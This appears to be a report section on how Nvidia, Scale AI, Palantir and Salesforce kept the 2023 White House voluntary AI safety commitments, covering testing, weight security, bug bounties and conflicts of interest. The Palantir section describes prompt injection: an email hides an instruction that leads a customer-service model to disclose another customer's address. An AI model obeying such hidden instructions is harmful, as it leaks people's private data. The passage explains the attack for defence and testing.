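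Dally is right that humans choose how much power to give a model, but the argument relies on people continuing to impose those limits even when they could make money by removing them. The September text lists tool use and self-replication among the risks to test for, and Nvidia now builds models specifically for agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps.

Dally preferred to regulate the uses of AI rather than the creation of models. His written testimony argued that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements", as medicine and banking already are. When he spoke, he said they "could be subject to enhanced licensing and certification requirements when necessary". Smith wanted licences for advanced models as well. Dally told Senator Jon Ossoff that it would be hard to regulate the creation of models, because people would create them in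 other countries and could carry the weights of even very large ones on a USB drive.

This approach would also suit a chipmaker. Requiring a licence to use AI in hospitals probably wouldn't reduce demand for chips much, but requiring one to train large models might. The USB drive is a good argument against controlling a model after someone has copied it, but a weaker one against controlling training, because training the largest models takes thousands of chips, which are much harder to move or hide.

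### The "chokepoint" and export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration had already restricted sales to China of certain high-performance chips, including Nvidia's best AI chips, and of equipment for making them. Blumenthal compared the restrictions with limits on nuclear technology and asked where the line should be for hardware.

Dally rejected the comparison. He had already written that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a 'chokepoint' to AI development". In his reply he said that other companies in the United States, Asia and Europe also made chips that could run AI. If customers couldn't buy from Nvidia, he argued, they would buy from another company. Programmers would then write their software for that company's chips, and the country that made them would take over America's lead.

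The last step is plausible, but it partly undercuts the first. Dally himself said that software makes chips useful, and he testified that Nvidia's community had over four million developers. A customer who lost access to Nvidia's chips would therefore struggle to switch quickly. Controls could slow that customer down for years, even if they also encouraged competitors. Smith accepted that rivals might fill the gap but said this couldn't settle the matter, because a company should sometimes turn down a sale to stop others from abusing its technology.

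The export controls may help explain why Nvidia signed. The Commerce Department administers the controls, and its secretary met the eight companies on the day they signed. Nvidia had good reason to seem cooperative, and it could do so easily by signing a pledge that didn't cover chips. But this is an inference, as nobody at the hearing connected the pledge with the controls, and neither did Nvidia in its blog post.

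### Nvidia's record with its own models

Nvidia scored better as a model developer than might be expected of a chipmaker. Wang and colleagues gave it two of the three points for testing. That matched Google and Meta and was more than any other company that joined in September received. Nvidia also got six of the seven points for public reporting, one more than OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta.

Nvidia earned one testing point for its internal AI red team, which covers misuse, harms to society and security. It earned another for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, which the scorers counted as external testing. It missed the third point because it described its risk areas only in general terms and didn't sufficiently cover weapons or hacking.

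Nvidia's reporting points come mainly from the documents for Nemotron-4 340B, an open-weight language model with 340 billion parameters that it released in 2024. The technical report gives benchmark results, tests for harms to society and findings from red-teaming. The model card, a standard summary for users, warns about toxic language and bias, and the licence lists prohibited uses.

Nvidia's favourite example of its safety work in 2023 was NeMo Guardrails, free software that developers can put around a language model to enforce their own rules. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Nvidia's own account of how it manages risk, describe checks at five points:

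- what the user types
- how the software prompts the model during a conversation
- the documents the model retrieves
- the tools it uses
- what it finally sends back

A check on the user's message might hide personal data before the model sees it, and a check on the model's reply might block the entire reply. Nvidia released the software in April 2023, five months before it signed the pledge, so the pledge can't have been the reason for the release.

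Nvidia automatically received four points for marking AI content, although it had an image generator. At the Senate hearing, Dally described the generator, Picasso, which the company trained on licensed photographs from Getty Images, with payments to the people who supplied them. Simkin and colleagues say hidden watermarks "may be used" with Nvidia's models, and leave visible watermarks to the companies that build on those models.

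### Security for models that anyone can download

Like the other September firms, Nvidia published nothing about securing model weights that satisfied the scorers. Wang and colleagues noted that the company offered customers services for securing AI systems and detecting insider threats, but didn't clearly disclose using such measures itself.

Open weights make this less worrying but don't fully excuse it. The third promise covers only unreleased weights, and someone who stole Nemotron-4 340B a month before its release would have gained only a month's head start. But if testers found that a model was too dangerous to publish, Nvidia would have to keep its weights secret, and many employees might already have had access to them. Nvidia therefore needs good security in place before it knows whether a model is safe to release.

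Simkin and colleagues propose allowing only essential staff to access a model once it shows frontier capabilities before release. This is useful, but the restriction may come too late. Under the September text, companies promise to limit access to the unreleased weights of any model in scope, whether or not it has shown such capabilities.

Publishing weights also makes mistakes hard to reverse. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce risk when people can download a model. Their measures for dealing with misuse include limiting how often someone can use a model, blocking abusive users and withdrawing the model. These measures work well if Nvidia runs the model on its own computers, but they do little about someone who already has a copy. That person can also choose not to install NeMo Guardrails.

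Nvidia also scored zero on flaw reports. Open weights don't excuse that score, since if anything they make a model easier for outsiders to study. Nvidia supports Garak, a public tool that automatically tries known attacks on language models, and volunteers add new ones. It also has a channel for reporting security vulnerabilities. Both help people find and report flaws, but neither is the bounty, contest or prize that the fourth promise calls for.

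### The 2025 risk framework

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, reporters asked the 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments. An Nvidia spokesperson said the company's position had not changed, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. The next year Nvidia published the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which applies from August 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among twelve such policies from AI developers.

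Nvidia rates the risk from each model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy separately on a scale of 1 to 5, and the highest rating becomes the model's overall risk level. Software that recognises objects in a shop would rate low, while an agent that acts without a user's approval would get a 5. At levels 1 and 2, engineers only have to document their test results. Level 4 requires a detailed assessment and a business unit leader's approval. At level 5, an independent committee must approve the assessment, although Nvidia's example of such a committee is its own ethics committee.

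The detailed assessment scores each possible hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Higher numbers for the last two mean a hazard is harder to detect or predict. The formula has no term for how many people would be hurt. A very unlikely catastrophe that is permanent, instant, hidden and random would score 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16. A frequent nuisance with middling values for everything else would score 4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1), also 16. The risk levels partly make up for this, because a frontier model automatically gets a 5 and the extra scrutiny that comes with it. Even so, the formula is a poor way to compare everyday problems with the weapons risks that Simkin and colleagues also list.

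Nvidia's framework defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence, and states that Nvidia isn't developing any. This definition resembles the scope clause in the July commitments. The September clause, which Nvidia signed, compares a new model with Nvidia's own best. Nvidia could therefore follow its framework exactly and still leave out precautions it promised in 2023.

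### The newest Nemotron models

Nvidia's ambitions for its models have grown since then. In June 2026 it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model that is newer than Nemotron-4 340B despite its lower number. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reported that tests by Artificial Analysis ranked it as the most intelligent open-weight model from a US developer. On the model card, NVIDIA (2026) calls it "frontier-scale" and recommends it for complex agents and "high-stakes analytical workloads".

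The card's main table of results covers coding, reasoning, following instructions and handling long documents. It includes a test of how often the model makes things up, but no test of dangerous knowledge about weapons. The card also refers readers to a separate technical report, so the table isn't Nvidia's full account of the model. In the card, Nvidia tells developers who build the model into a product to do further safety testing for their particular use. That is reasonable, because Nvidia can't foresee every product, but those developers are poorly placed to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

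Nvidia and several partners are developing an "open frontier model" as the foundation for a larger family, Nemotron 4, according to Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents*. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) reported that Nvidia wants to challenge the world's best open models. Nvidia's 2025 statement that it had no frontier models in development now looks out of date, unless the company keeps to its stricter definition, which excludes a model that leads only among open models.

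The first Nemotron 4 model is due in early 2027, according to *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At the same event on 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tests to help companies assess cybersecurity, bias and data protection risks when they deploy a model. Microsoft and Scale AI are among the contributors. This is the kind of work on shared standards that Nvidia committed to in the second promise, although it again leaves much of the testing to the customer.

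## Scale AI: a data and evaluation supplier

Scale AI sells the kind of testing that Nvidia leaves to its customers, and much of the human work needed to train a model. It began in 2016 with many contractors who labelled text and images, as Metz reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). For example, people have to mark pedestrians in thousands of street scenes before a carmaker's software can recognise them.

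Chatbots need a different kind of labelling. Some contractors write good answers to questions, and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. Others read two of the model's answers and pick the better one. With enough of these choices, the developer can train the model towards answers that people prefer. Other contractors try to make the model misbehave. Scale recruited specialists, such as historians and scientists, for the harder work, and a single annotation could cost as much as $100, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025).

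Most of the firms that made the commitments in July were Scale customers. In his December *Written Statement for the National Security AI Insight Forum*, Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang (2023), told senators that the company's work "powers every leading large language model", and named OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. They used Scale for training data, red-teaming or other testing, though he didn't specify which company bought which service. Google, which he didn't name, spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, according to Reuters' sources. That was about a sixth of Scale's revenue.

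In May 2023 Scale also launched its own product, Donovan, a platform that lets defence and intelligence staff use a language model with government data. Wang told the senators that it was the first such model on a classified US government network.

### The promises from a supplier's position

Most of the specific promises apply to whoever releases a model, and in 2023 that was usually Scale's customer. Under the first promise, for example, companies bring in "independent domain experts" to test major public releases. Scale could supply those experts, but if they found that a model gave useful help with a cyberattack, the developer would decide whether to retrain the model, delay it or release it anyway. Scale could refuse to do more work for that developer, but it would lose a large customer and the developer might still release the model.

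The customer also controlled the model's weights. Testers usually don't need a copy of a model because they can send it questions and read its answers. The customer was responsible for the public report on the model's limits and test results, so Scale might have written half the tests in it without any control over which results appeared.

Scale had more to offer on sharing information. A supplier that tests models for several rivals may be the first to notice that the same trick gets past all their safeguards. Scale's signing-day post, *Our Commitments to Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), cited the company's "unique vantage point across the AI ecosystem". But customers that pay for tests normally expect the findings to stay private, and the September text lets contracts limit what a company shares. In their scoring study, Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may lack the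 authority to disclose such information on their own.

Scale could have asked for that authority through a standard contract clause, which might have let it warn other developers about a serious flaw without naming the customer. The pledge didn't require this, and a supplier that insisted on it might have lost work to competitors.

### What the text leaves out

The September commitments do not mention training data, although that was Scale's main business. Alexandr Wang told the senators that an AI system can be no better than its training data. He asked Congress for $500 million to prepare government datasets and $100 million for testing.

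Testing a finished model doesn't fully make up for poor data. If contractors tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the model will learn to sound confident even when it is wrong, and testers with the same tendency may not notice. Data quality also affected Scale's sales. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI had come to need more data expertise than Scale could provide.

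The text is equally silent on the people who do the labelling. It mentions workers only once, in a promise to support training that helps them benefit from AI. Scale's treatment of its own workers has led to several disputes:

- **Employment status.** Scale paid $12.5 million over claims that it had wrongly treated workers as independent contractors, according to the law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*. In California, that status affects whether a worker is entitled to the minimum wage.
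- **Unpaid time.** Gazetteer SF described a lawsuit alleging that Scale allotted a fixed time to each task and didn't pay for work beyond it. The US Department of Labor dropped its own investigation of the company.
- **Surveillance.** In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier, a Scale platform with more than 900,000 freelancers. The complaints alleged that up to 19 trackers followed people as they worked and recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarised a Reuters report.

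Scale rejected the surveillance allegations the next day. It said it disclosed its practices and that contributors agreed to them, as Popular AI reported in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026). No regulator had found wrongdoing by early November. Consent is a limited defence, since a freelancer who refuses the tracking presumably loses the work. Signatories of the pledge promised to advance privacy in general, but the text doesn't connect that promise with the people who train and test the models.

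These conditions also matter for safety. Red-teamers may spend hours writing and reading disturbing material, and contractors sued Scale over their exposure to it. A tester who is exhausted, or who loses pay after a fixed number of minutes, has less reason to follow up an odd answer.

The third omission from the commitments is protection for customers' secrets. The promise on model weights concerns a company's own intellectual property, but Scale's most sensitive holdings belonged to other companies. According to Reuters, these companies often gave Scale proprietary data and early versions of products. Scale managed some of this work in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider reviewed 85 such documents, covering projects for Google, Meta and xAI, and found that outsiders could edit some of them. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects,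 according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

This was a basic security failure, but it probably wouldn't have broken the third promise, because instruction manuals aren't model weights. A pledge written with suppliers in mind would have covered it.

### Why Scale signed

In its post, Scale called the commitments "critical to the future of AI" and gave a practical reason for them as well as a moral one. Alexandr Wang said that developers must understand a model's weaknesses to improve it. On this view, safety testing doesn't compete with progress, because a test that exposes a dangerous answer may also expose a gap in the model's abilities. This is often true, but less so when a test shows that a model is too good at something, such as finding ways into a computer network.

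Scale also wrote that keeping the commitments was "contingent on robust foundation model testing and evaluation", a service it sold. It had published its approach to testing and built a testing platform, which it supplied for a large public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August 2023. A promise by other companies to use outside testers could bring Scale more customers.

Scale continued to promote testing in its later lobbying. Alexandr Wang urged senators to make the Defense Department test AI systems before deploying them, with stricter tests for riskier uses. In February 2024 the department gave Scale a one-year contract to develop a way to test language models. When Scale joined a government consortium on AI safety, it praised the administration for recognising that testing and red-teaming were "the best ways" to make AI safe, and ended the announcement with a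 link to its own testing services.

Scale's advice may still be sound. The Defense Department tests nearly everything else it buys, so it would be odd to exempt AI. But Scale's commercial interest is a reason to ask whether it favoured the kinds of safety work it could sell. Its signing-day post covers evaluation at length but doesn't mention how labelling workers should be treated or how a supplier should protect its customers' data.

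### The evaluation lab and the government's first outside tester

Within three months of signing, Scale set up a research group, the Safety, Evaluation and Alignment Lab (SEAL), to develop tests and publish research on them. One early result was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which measures a model's knowledge that might help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. Scale AI's *Introducing WMDP* said that existing tests for such abilities were limited and manual. A model's knowledge is only a rough measure of danger, since a person also needs materials and practical skill, but a shared test lets developers compare models without each inventing their own.

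SEAL also studied how testers attack models. In one project, people questioned a model over several turns of conversation instead of sending a single hostile question. Another project tested AI systems that browse the web. With the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, SEAL created Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions for the strongest models. This public work is useful and fits the pledge to advance research on red-teaming better than anything Scale did privately for customers. It also helped sales, since Scale AI listed the lab and the weapons test among its credentials when it offered evaluation services to government.

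In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, chose Scale as the first outside company authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute already had direct testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Scale would give smaller developers a way to have their models tested.

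Under the arrangement, the institute and SEAL would design the tests together. A developer could volunteer a model for Scale to test. The developer would then decide whether to share the results with the US institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale AI said this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing facilities.

The arrangement was a fairly light form of oversight. Developers could withhold bad results, so governments might see mostly good ones. The announced subjects were mathematics, reasoning and coding, which are easier to mark than questions about weapons and less directly related to harm. Scale pointed out that developers could use the results to improve their models' performance before release, so for them the service was partly a safety check and partly product testing.

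### Defense Llama

By then Scale had also moved closer to being a model developer. In November 2024 it announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 that it had adapted for US national security work and offered through Donovan. Meta had done the expensive initial training, but Scale changed how the model behaved, which alone can create new risks. A model for military planners has to answer some questions that a public chatbot should refuse, so a buyer could learn little about the adapted version from Meta's own safety tests.

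Little of the pledge applies to Defense Llama, regardless of how powerful the model is, because the White House text requires testing and a published report only for "public" releases. Scale offered the model only inside controlled government systems, so it arguably never had a public release. The duty to guard unreleased weights is not limited to public releases and could cover the adapted version, if Scale counts as the company that produced it.

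There are good reasons not to publish a military model's flaws, but the model could still be tested privately. Alexandr Wang had argued for this when he asked Congress to require tests before military deployment. Scale had moved far from its 2023 position and was now adapting a model, selling it and advising the same customer on how to test such models.

### Meta's investment and the customers' reaction

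In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, in a deal that valued the company at about $29 billion. The stake carried no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Alexandr Wang left Scale to lead Meta's effort to build more powerful AI, and some of his staff went with him.

Several of Meta's rivals pulled back within days. Google, Scale's largest customer, had expected to spend about $200 million that year but now planned to leave, Reuters reported. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI wanted to leave. They were mainly concerned about secrecy, because a labelling order can reveal what a developer thinks its model is bad at, and therefore what it is working on. Meta would now own nearly half of the company that received those orders.

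The deal doesn't explain all the losses. Google had been looking for other suppliers for more than a year. OpenAI, which got only a small part of its data from Scale, had started winding down their work together before the investment. Some of the loudest comments about neutrality came from competitors hoping to win the business, including Jonathan Siddharth, who said neutrality was "no longer optional, it's essential" while running Turing, a rival to Scale.

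Scale replied that it remained independent. Lennon and Levinson (2025) wrote in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. Alexandr Wang would stay on the board but take no part in daily operations, and he would step aside where his two roles conflicted. The interim chief executive, Jason Droege, promised that Scale would stay "model-agnostic" and publish "unbiased leaderboards" showing the strengths and weaknesses of every model.

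### Can Scale be an independent expert?

The pledge doesn't define "independent". At a minimum, a tester should have nothing to gain or lose from the result. Scale arguably failed that standard even before Meta's investment, because it tested models for companies that also bought its training data. A harsh report might annoy a customer worth a sixth of Scale's revenue, or expose faults in data that Scale had supplied. Accountants face a similar problem when they advise a company and then audit it. Many buyers accept paid auditors anyway, but auditors work under professional rules and can be sued, while AI testers have far fewer rules and face much less risk of lawsuits.

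Meta's 49% stake in Scale made matters worse, though how much depends on whose model Scale is testing. The conflict of interest is clear when it tests a Meta model, because Scale's largest shareholder benefits from a good result and Scale's founder is responsible for the model. Stepping aside from board decisions does little about this, since the testers still know that Meta owns nearly half the company. A developer that needs an independent check on its model shouldn't be able to get one from a firm in which it holds such a large stake.

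Scale might be tempted to mark down a rival's model, such as one from Google or OpenAI, but access is the bigger problem. Good testing before release requires a close look at an unfinished product, and a developer that doesn't trust the tester will show it less. Scale's promises to keep data separate and restrict access address this problem, but they are hard for an outsider to check, and the open Google Docs gave customers a reason to doubt them.

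A small developer that doesn't compete with Meta has less reason to worry about bias from Scale. Scale also has limited room to favour anyone if the government helped design the test and the questions have clear right answers. Scale can therefore still evaluate some models. Its published tests are useful whoever owns the company, because other researchers can run them and check the results. Its private verdicts depend much more on trust, and for Meta's models they shouldn't count as the independent testing promised in the pledge.

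The objection to the deal is that it gives Scale an incentive to skew tests in Meta's favour. The reporting on the deal contains no accusation that Scale had done so. Scale could reduce the incentive by declining to certify Meta's models or by having another organisation repeat its tests.

### Scale in 2026

Scale's tie to Meta has lasted. In June 2025 Scale said Alexandr Wang's position was like that of any outside director. By December 2026 he was both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026).

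Some of the customers seem to have stayed or come back. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves leading AI developers, and that OpenAI and Google were still among the team's clients. Scale said it was still investing in that business. It had about 1,300 full-time employees by the middle of the year, after cutting roughly 14% of its staff about a month after the Meta deal.

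Scale's growth now lies in its applications business, which it expected to overtake its data business within 18 months, as Dina reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (2026). DeSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, became Scale's chief executive in August 2026. The company has signed deals to build AI systems for the hospital group Mayo Clinic and the law firm Simpson Thacher. In this work Scale decides what to test and can invite outsiders to report faults, so those two promises suit it better than they did in 2023. However, the scope clause may still exclude these systems if they run on other companies' models.

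## Palantir and Salesforce: firms that build applications

Palantir and Salesforce were already selling applications when they signed the pledge, and they could build them on models that other companies had trained. When they do, at least three organisations influence what the system does: the model's developer, the firm that builds the application, and the customer that uses it. The September text acknowledges that responsibilities differ by role but doesn't specify which responsibilities belong to each.

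### AIP and Einstein in 2023

Palantir's software brings an organisation's scattered data together so that staff can search it and act on it. Its older platforms are Gotham and Foundry. Customers could already build their own models in Foundry, which Palantir (2023) described as infrastructure for users to "develop, evaluate, deploy, and maintain" them. In 2023, Palantir launched the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which added language models.

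Suppose a factory manager wants to know which orders a late shipment will delay. AIP can give a language model access to the relevant stock records, let it run a forecasting tool, and present the model's suggested schedule for the manager to approve. The language model is only one component, and Palantir doesn't need to have trained it.

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep track of sales and customers, and it called the AI features in that software Einstein. Some features predicted, for example, which customers were likely to buy. Newer ones used language models to write text, such as marketing emails. Salesforce also trained small language models. XGen-7B, from 2023, had about seven billion parameters, roughly a fiftieth as many as the Nemotron model that Nvidia released the following year.

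Salesforce's AI features can use models that Salesforce runs, models from outside companies, or a model the customer supplies, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Requests to Einstein's models pass through the Einstein Trust Layer, software that screens requests and replies. It can, for example, remove personal details from a request or flag a toxic reply. Salesforce says the model doesn't keep the request or the reply.

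### Who tests the system, reports on it and guards the weights?

The answer depends largely on where the model comes from:

| Source of the model | Who can test it before release | Who holds the weights | What the application firm controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application firm trains it | The application firm | The application firm | The model and everything around it |
| Another company runs it on its own computers | That company | That company | Instructions, data, tools and checks on replies |
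| The application firm runs an open-weight model | The original developer | Anyone who downloads them | The same, plus any further training |
| The customer supplies it | The customer or its supplier | The customer or its supplier | The same, perhaps without knowing the model well |

The pledge assigns testing to the model's developer, which makes sense for some risks. If a developer has already checked whether its model helps with biological weapons, application firms would mostly waste money by repeating the test. But this works only if the developer signed the pledge and kept it. Palantir could build on a model whose developer hadn't signed, and the pledge would then require neither company to test it.

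Other risks appear only after the application firm has connected the model to data and tools. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in text that the model will read. For example, an email to a shop's customer service desk might tell the model to reply with another customer's address. The developer can train its model to resist these attacks. But only the application firm and the shop know whether the model can look up addresses, so they have to test whether it can be tricked into revealing them.

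The same is true of public reporting. A developer can publish how often its model produces made-up information, but someone using AIP needs to know how often the whole system produces errors. Palantir could publish that without having a model of its own, and the heading of the sixth promise mentions systems. Wang and colleagues, who scored Palantir on AIP, found public descriptions of what the platform could do and which uses were suitable or prohibited. They found nothing on its limitations, and only general ethical principles on its risks to society.

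Weights are simpler, because whoever stores a copy has to guard it. A firm that sends requests to a model on another company's computers has no weights to lose, but it does have its customers' data and usually an API key, a kind of password that lets its software use the model. The third promise doesn't cover the data or the key. A thief could use the key to run up a large bill, though not to copy the model, and could do much more harm with the data.

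### Palantir's reasons and its ethics policies

Akash Jain, the head of Palantir's US government business, gave the company's main public explanation for signing. In a statement that FedScoop published, he said the commitments would advance AI governance, which was "essential for open competition and maintaining US leadership in innovation and technology". He didn't explain how the commitments would help competition.

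Palantir had stressed American leadership before. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, had told a Senate committee that a pause in AI development could let China overtake the United States, according to Gizmodo's 2023 report on the signing. He wanted the US to spend more of its defence budget on "capabilities that will terrify our adversaries". The pledge required no pause and set no limit on military sales, so Palantir could sign it without changing its position. The company didn't answer Gizmodo's questions about its military and government AI contracts.

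Palantir had been more willing to discuss the ethics of such work in general. *OSTP National Priorities on AI*, a submission to the White House science office by Bowman and Jagasia of Palantir's privacy staff, cited the company's evidence to a British parliamentary committee on AI in weapons. When a human rights organisation asked in May 2023 how Palantir checked the use of generative AI in conflicts, a spokesperson pointed to the company's ethics policy, which asserts "an ethics of technology that applies to the full contexts of its use" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Palantir response to the use of generative AI in conflict contexts*, 2023).

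This standard is more demanding than the pledge, whose scope clause depends only on how powerful the model is. It is also better for an application firm, because software that summarises reports may be harmless in a warehouse but dangerous when an army uses it to choose targets, even if the model is the same.

Palantir has a Privacy and Civil Liberties Engineering team that turns such principles into product features. In a white paper on responsible AI, Palantir argued that engineers who build AI platforms have "a crucial role" and should apply ordinary software methods, such as keeping a record of every change. Palantir's *AI ethics and governance*, which was online in August 2026, describes many of the resulting tools:

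- A scanner looks for sensitive attributes in data before anyone trains a model on it.
- An evaluation tool compares how well a model performs for different groups of people.
- AIP Evals runs an AI function on many test cases, and users can change the inputs to see what happens.
- Checkpoints ask a user to acknowledge and justify a decision that the AI suggested.
- Audit logs record who made which decision and when.

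These tools are useful, but customers decide how to use most of them. Palantir refers to "mandatory human oversight mechanisms" in one passage, but elsewhere it tells customers to configure approval steps to suit their organisation and says that ways to opt out of AI assistance "can be built" into an application. An army that wants quick decisions could presumably configure fewer approvals than a hospital.

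The tools also don't show that Palantir tested AIP itself. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of red-teaming by its staff or outsiders, and no mention of AI in its existing bug bounties. Palantir may have tested privately. Customers' tests may be more realistic because they use the customers' own data, but a hospital and a retailer could each miss a flaw that affects everyone. Palantir could look for such a flaw once on behalf of all its customers.

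Palantir got no credit for sharing information with the government either, although the government is one of its main customers. Wang and colleagues found no sharing outside its sales relationships, and the contracts weren't described publicly. A contract might require Palantir to report faults to the agency that bought the software, but other agencies and the public might not learn of them.

### How customers use a system

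The September text contains little about how models are used. The sixth promise commits companies to publishing which uses of a model are appropriate and which aren't. They don't promise to turn away a customer, check what customers do, or investigate when something goes wrong.

Companies with opposite policies could therefore sign the same text. Salesforce bars customers from using its generative AI to develop weapons, and says the tools aren't intended for uses that could kill or seriously injure people, including warfare. Palantir sells to armed forces, and according to Gizmodo, its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in 2023 that the Ukrainian military was using its software for battlefield targeting.

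Gizmodo noted reports from 2019 that Palantir had taken over Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to look for people and possible targets in drone footage. Google had dropped the work in 2018 after protests.

An analyst using such a system might pick a building as a target because of a record that is years out of date. Red-teaming the AI model would probably not prevent the mistake, since a model can reason well from old information. More relevant safeguards would show the age and source of each record and stop the process when someone raises a warning. Karp had asked for something similar in February 2023, when he said that military AI needed "transparency on the data sources" and that the law should require it, but the pledge he later joined includes no such requirement.

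### Salesforce's progress report

Salesforce presented its signature as part of its work with governments on "responsible, risk-based, and globally applicable AI norms", in the words of a later Salesforce article. On 23 September 2024, about a year after signing, it published Salesforce's *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024), a summary of a longer white paper. The summary has an entry for each promise:

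| Promise | What Salesforce reported | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises | Well, but without the risks they covered |
| 2. Sharing information | Over 20 public articles, and guides for customers | Partly, as it mentions no private warnings to other firms |
| 3. Guarding weights | Security reviews, safe storage for API keys, separate zones for systems | Loosely, as it doesn't state who can reach the weights |
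| 4. Flaw reports | Over $18.9 million for its bug bounty, and a feedback tool | Unclear whether the bounty covered AI |
| 5. Marking AI content | Over 350 ethics reviews, which led to over 100 standard safeguards | Barely, as it doesn't mention marking pictures or sound |
| 6. Public reporting | Product documentation, and model cards for predictive AI | Partly, as the pledge concerns generative AI |
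| 7. Research on harms | Studies of trust in AI, and free software for checking generated text | Well |
| 8. Society's great problems | Support for nonprofits that build AI tools for climate work | Well for that programme |

Salesforce filled in every row, including those that hardly applied to it. It would have told readers more by writing that Einstein's text features needed no watermark, or that outside developers held the weights of some of its models. On the third promise, the company described how it protects an application, which is probably what its customers cared about, but not how it guarded XGen.

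The best-known figure in the report is a 35% reduction in "toxic, biased, or unsafe outputs" for one marketing feature. That could mean a drop from 200 bad replies per 1,000 tests to 130, or from 20 to 13. Salesforce didn't give the starting rate or the number of tests in the summary, and it combined three kinds of fault that may have improved by different amounts.

Salesforce's 2025 report to the G7 and the OECD has more useful figures, which show how bad the problem was and how much of it remained. Working with a partner company, Salesforce cut the rate of biased outputs from 69% to 4%. These rates probably came from prompts that testers wrote to provoke bias, in which case they don't show how often an ordinary user would see a biased reply.

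According to the 2025 report, Salesforce starts testing a model by scoring it on measures such as bias, privacy and robustness. If one score is low, testers concentrate on that weakness to find out what the model actually does, and the product team then improves the model or adds a safeguard. The company acknowledges that a toxicity score doesn't show how severe the toxic replies are, and that a model may score well because its training data included the test.

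People write some of the attacks Salesforce uses in testing. Others come from fuzzing, in which software randomly varies attacks that have already worked, sends them to the model and checks each reply. Employees also used the AI while playing detailed invented characters, to find subtler bias than a hostile prompt would reveal. Salesforce said it tested before launch and with non-confidential data. This protects customers, but it could miss leaks that occur only when a customer connects its own records.

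This is good evidence that Salesforce had a testing programme, but Wang and colleagues gave it no points for testing. They were unsure which risks the internal exercises covered and whether the two external ones were organised well enough to count. It seems to have been a close call, because in another version of their table they gave Salesforce a point for each kind of exercise based on the same numbers. Either decision is defensible because the pledge is vaguely worded.

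By 2025 Salesforce had also given more detail about its security. It said that users need temporary credentials and a second proof of identity to access the models it hosts, and that it logs what they do. These controls are closer to the third promise than safe storage for API keys is. But they follow Salesforce's normal standards for all its live systems, and it described its insider threat programme as covering "general operations". The scorers wanted measures specific to AI, so the new disclosures might still not have earned a point.

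### The dispute over the bug bounty

Salesforce counted its bug bounty towards the fourth promise. Wang and colleagues agreed that the programme existed but didn't count it, because they disagreed with Salesforce about what it covered.

An existing bounty counts under the White House text if it includes AI systems. Salesforce's $18.9 million was for a bounty across all its technology, and most of the money may have gone to ordinary software flaws. Paying a researcher who finds a way into a sales database doesn't show that the company would pay for a prompt that makes Einstein reveal private data. Wang and colleagues noted that Salesforce hadn't specified that its AI systems were covered, and on the evidence available at the end of 2024, they were right to withhold the points.

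In April 2025, however, Salesforce reported "focused bug bounties for product features and models", including a recent one on the model behind Einstein for Developers. Its total investment in bounties had risen to more than $23 million, though it still didn't say how much of that was for AI.

Salesforce's bounty for a named model answers the main objection, but the fourth promise concerns discovery by outsiders, and the bounty may not have been open to them. Salesforce described its programme partly as an incentive for its own employees. It also said that customers, partners and the public could report problems through the bounty programme, but it did not specify who could enter the bounty for Einstein for Developers. If outsiders could, Salesforce has probably kept the fourth promise, and the zero in the scoring study is out of date.

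### Has Palantir published an account?

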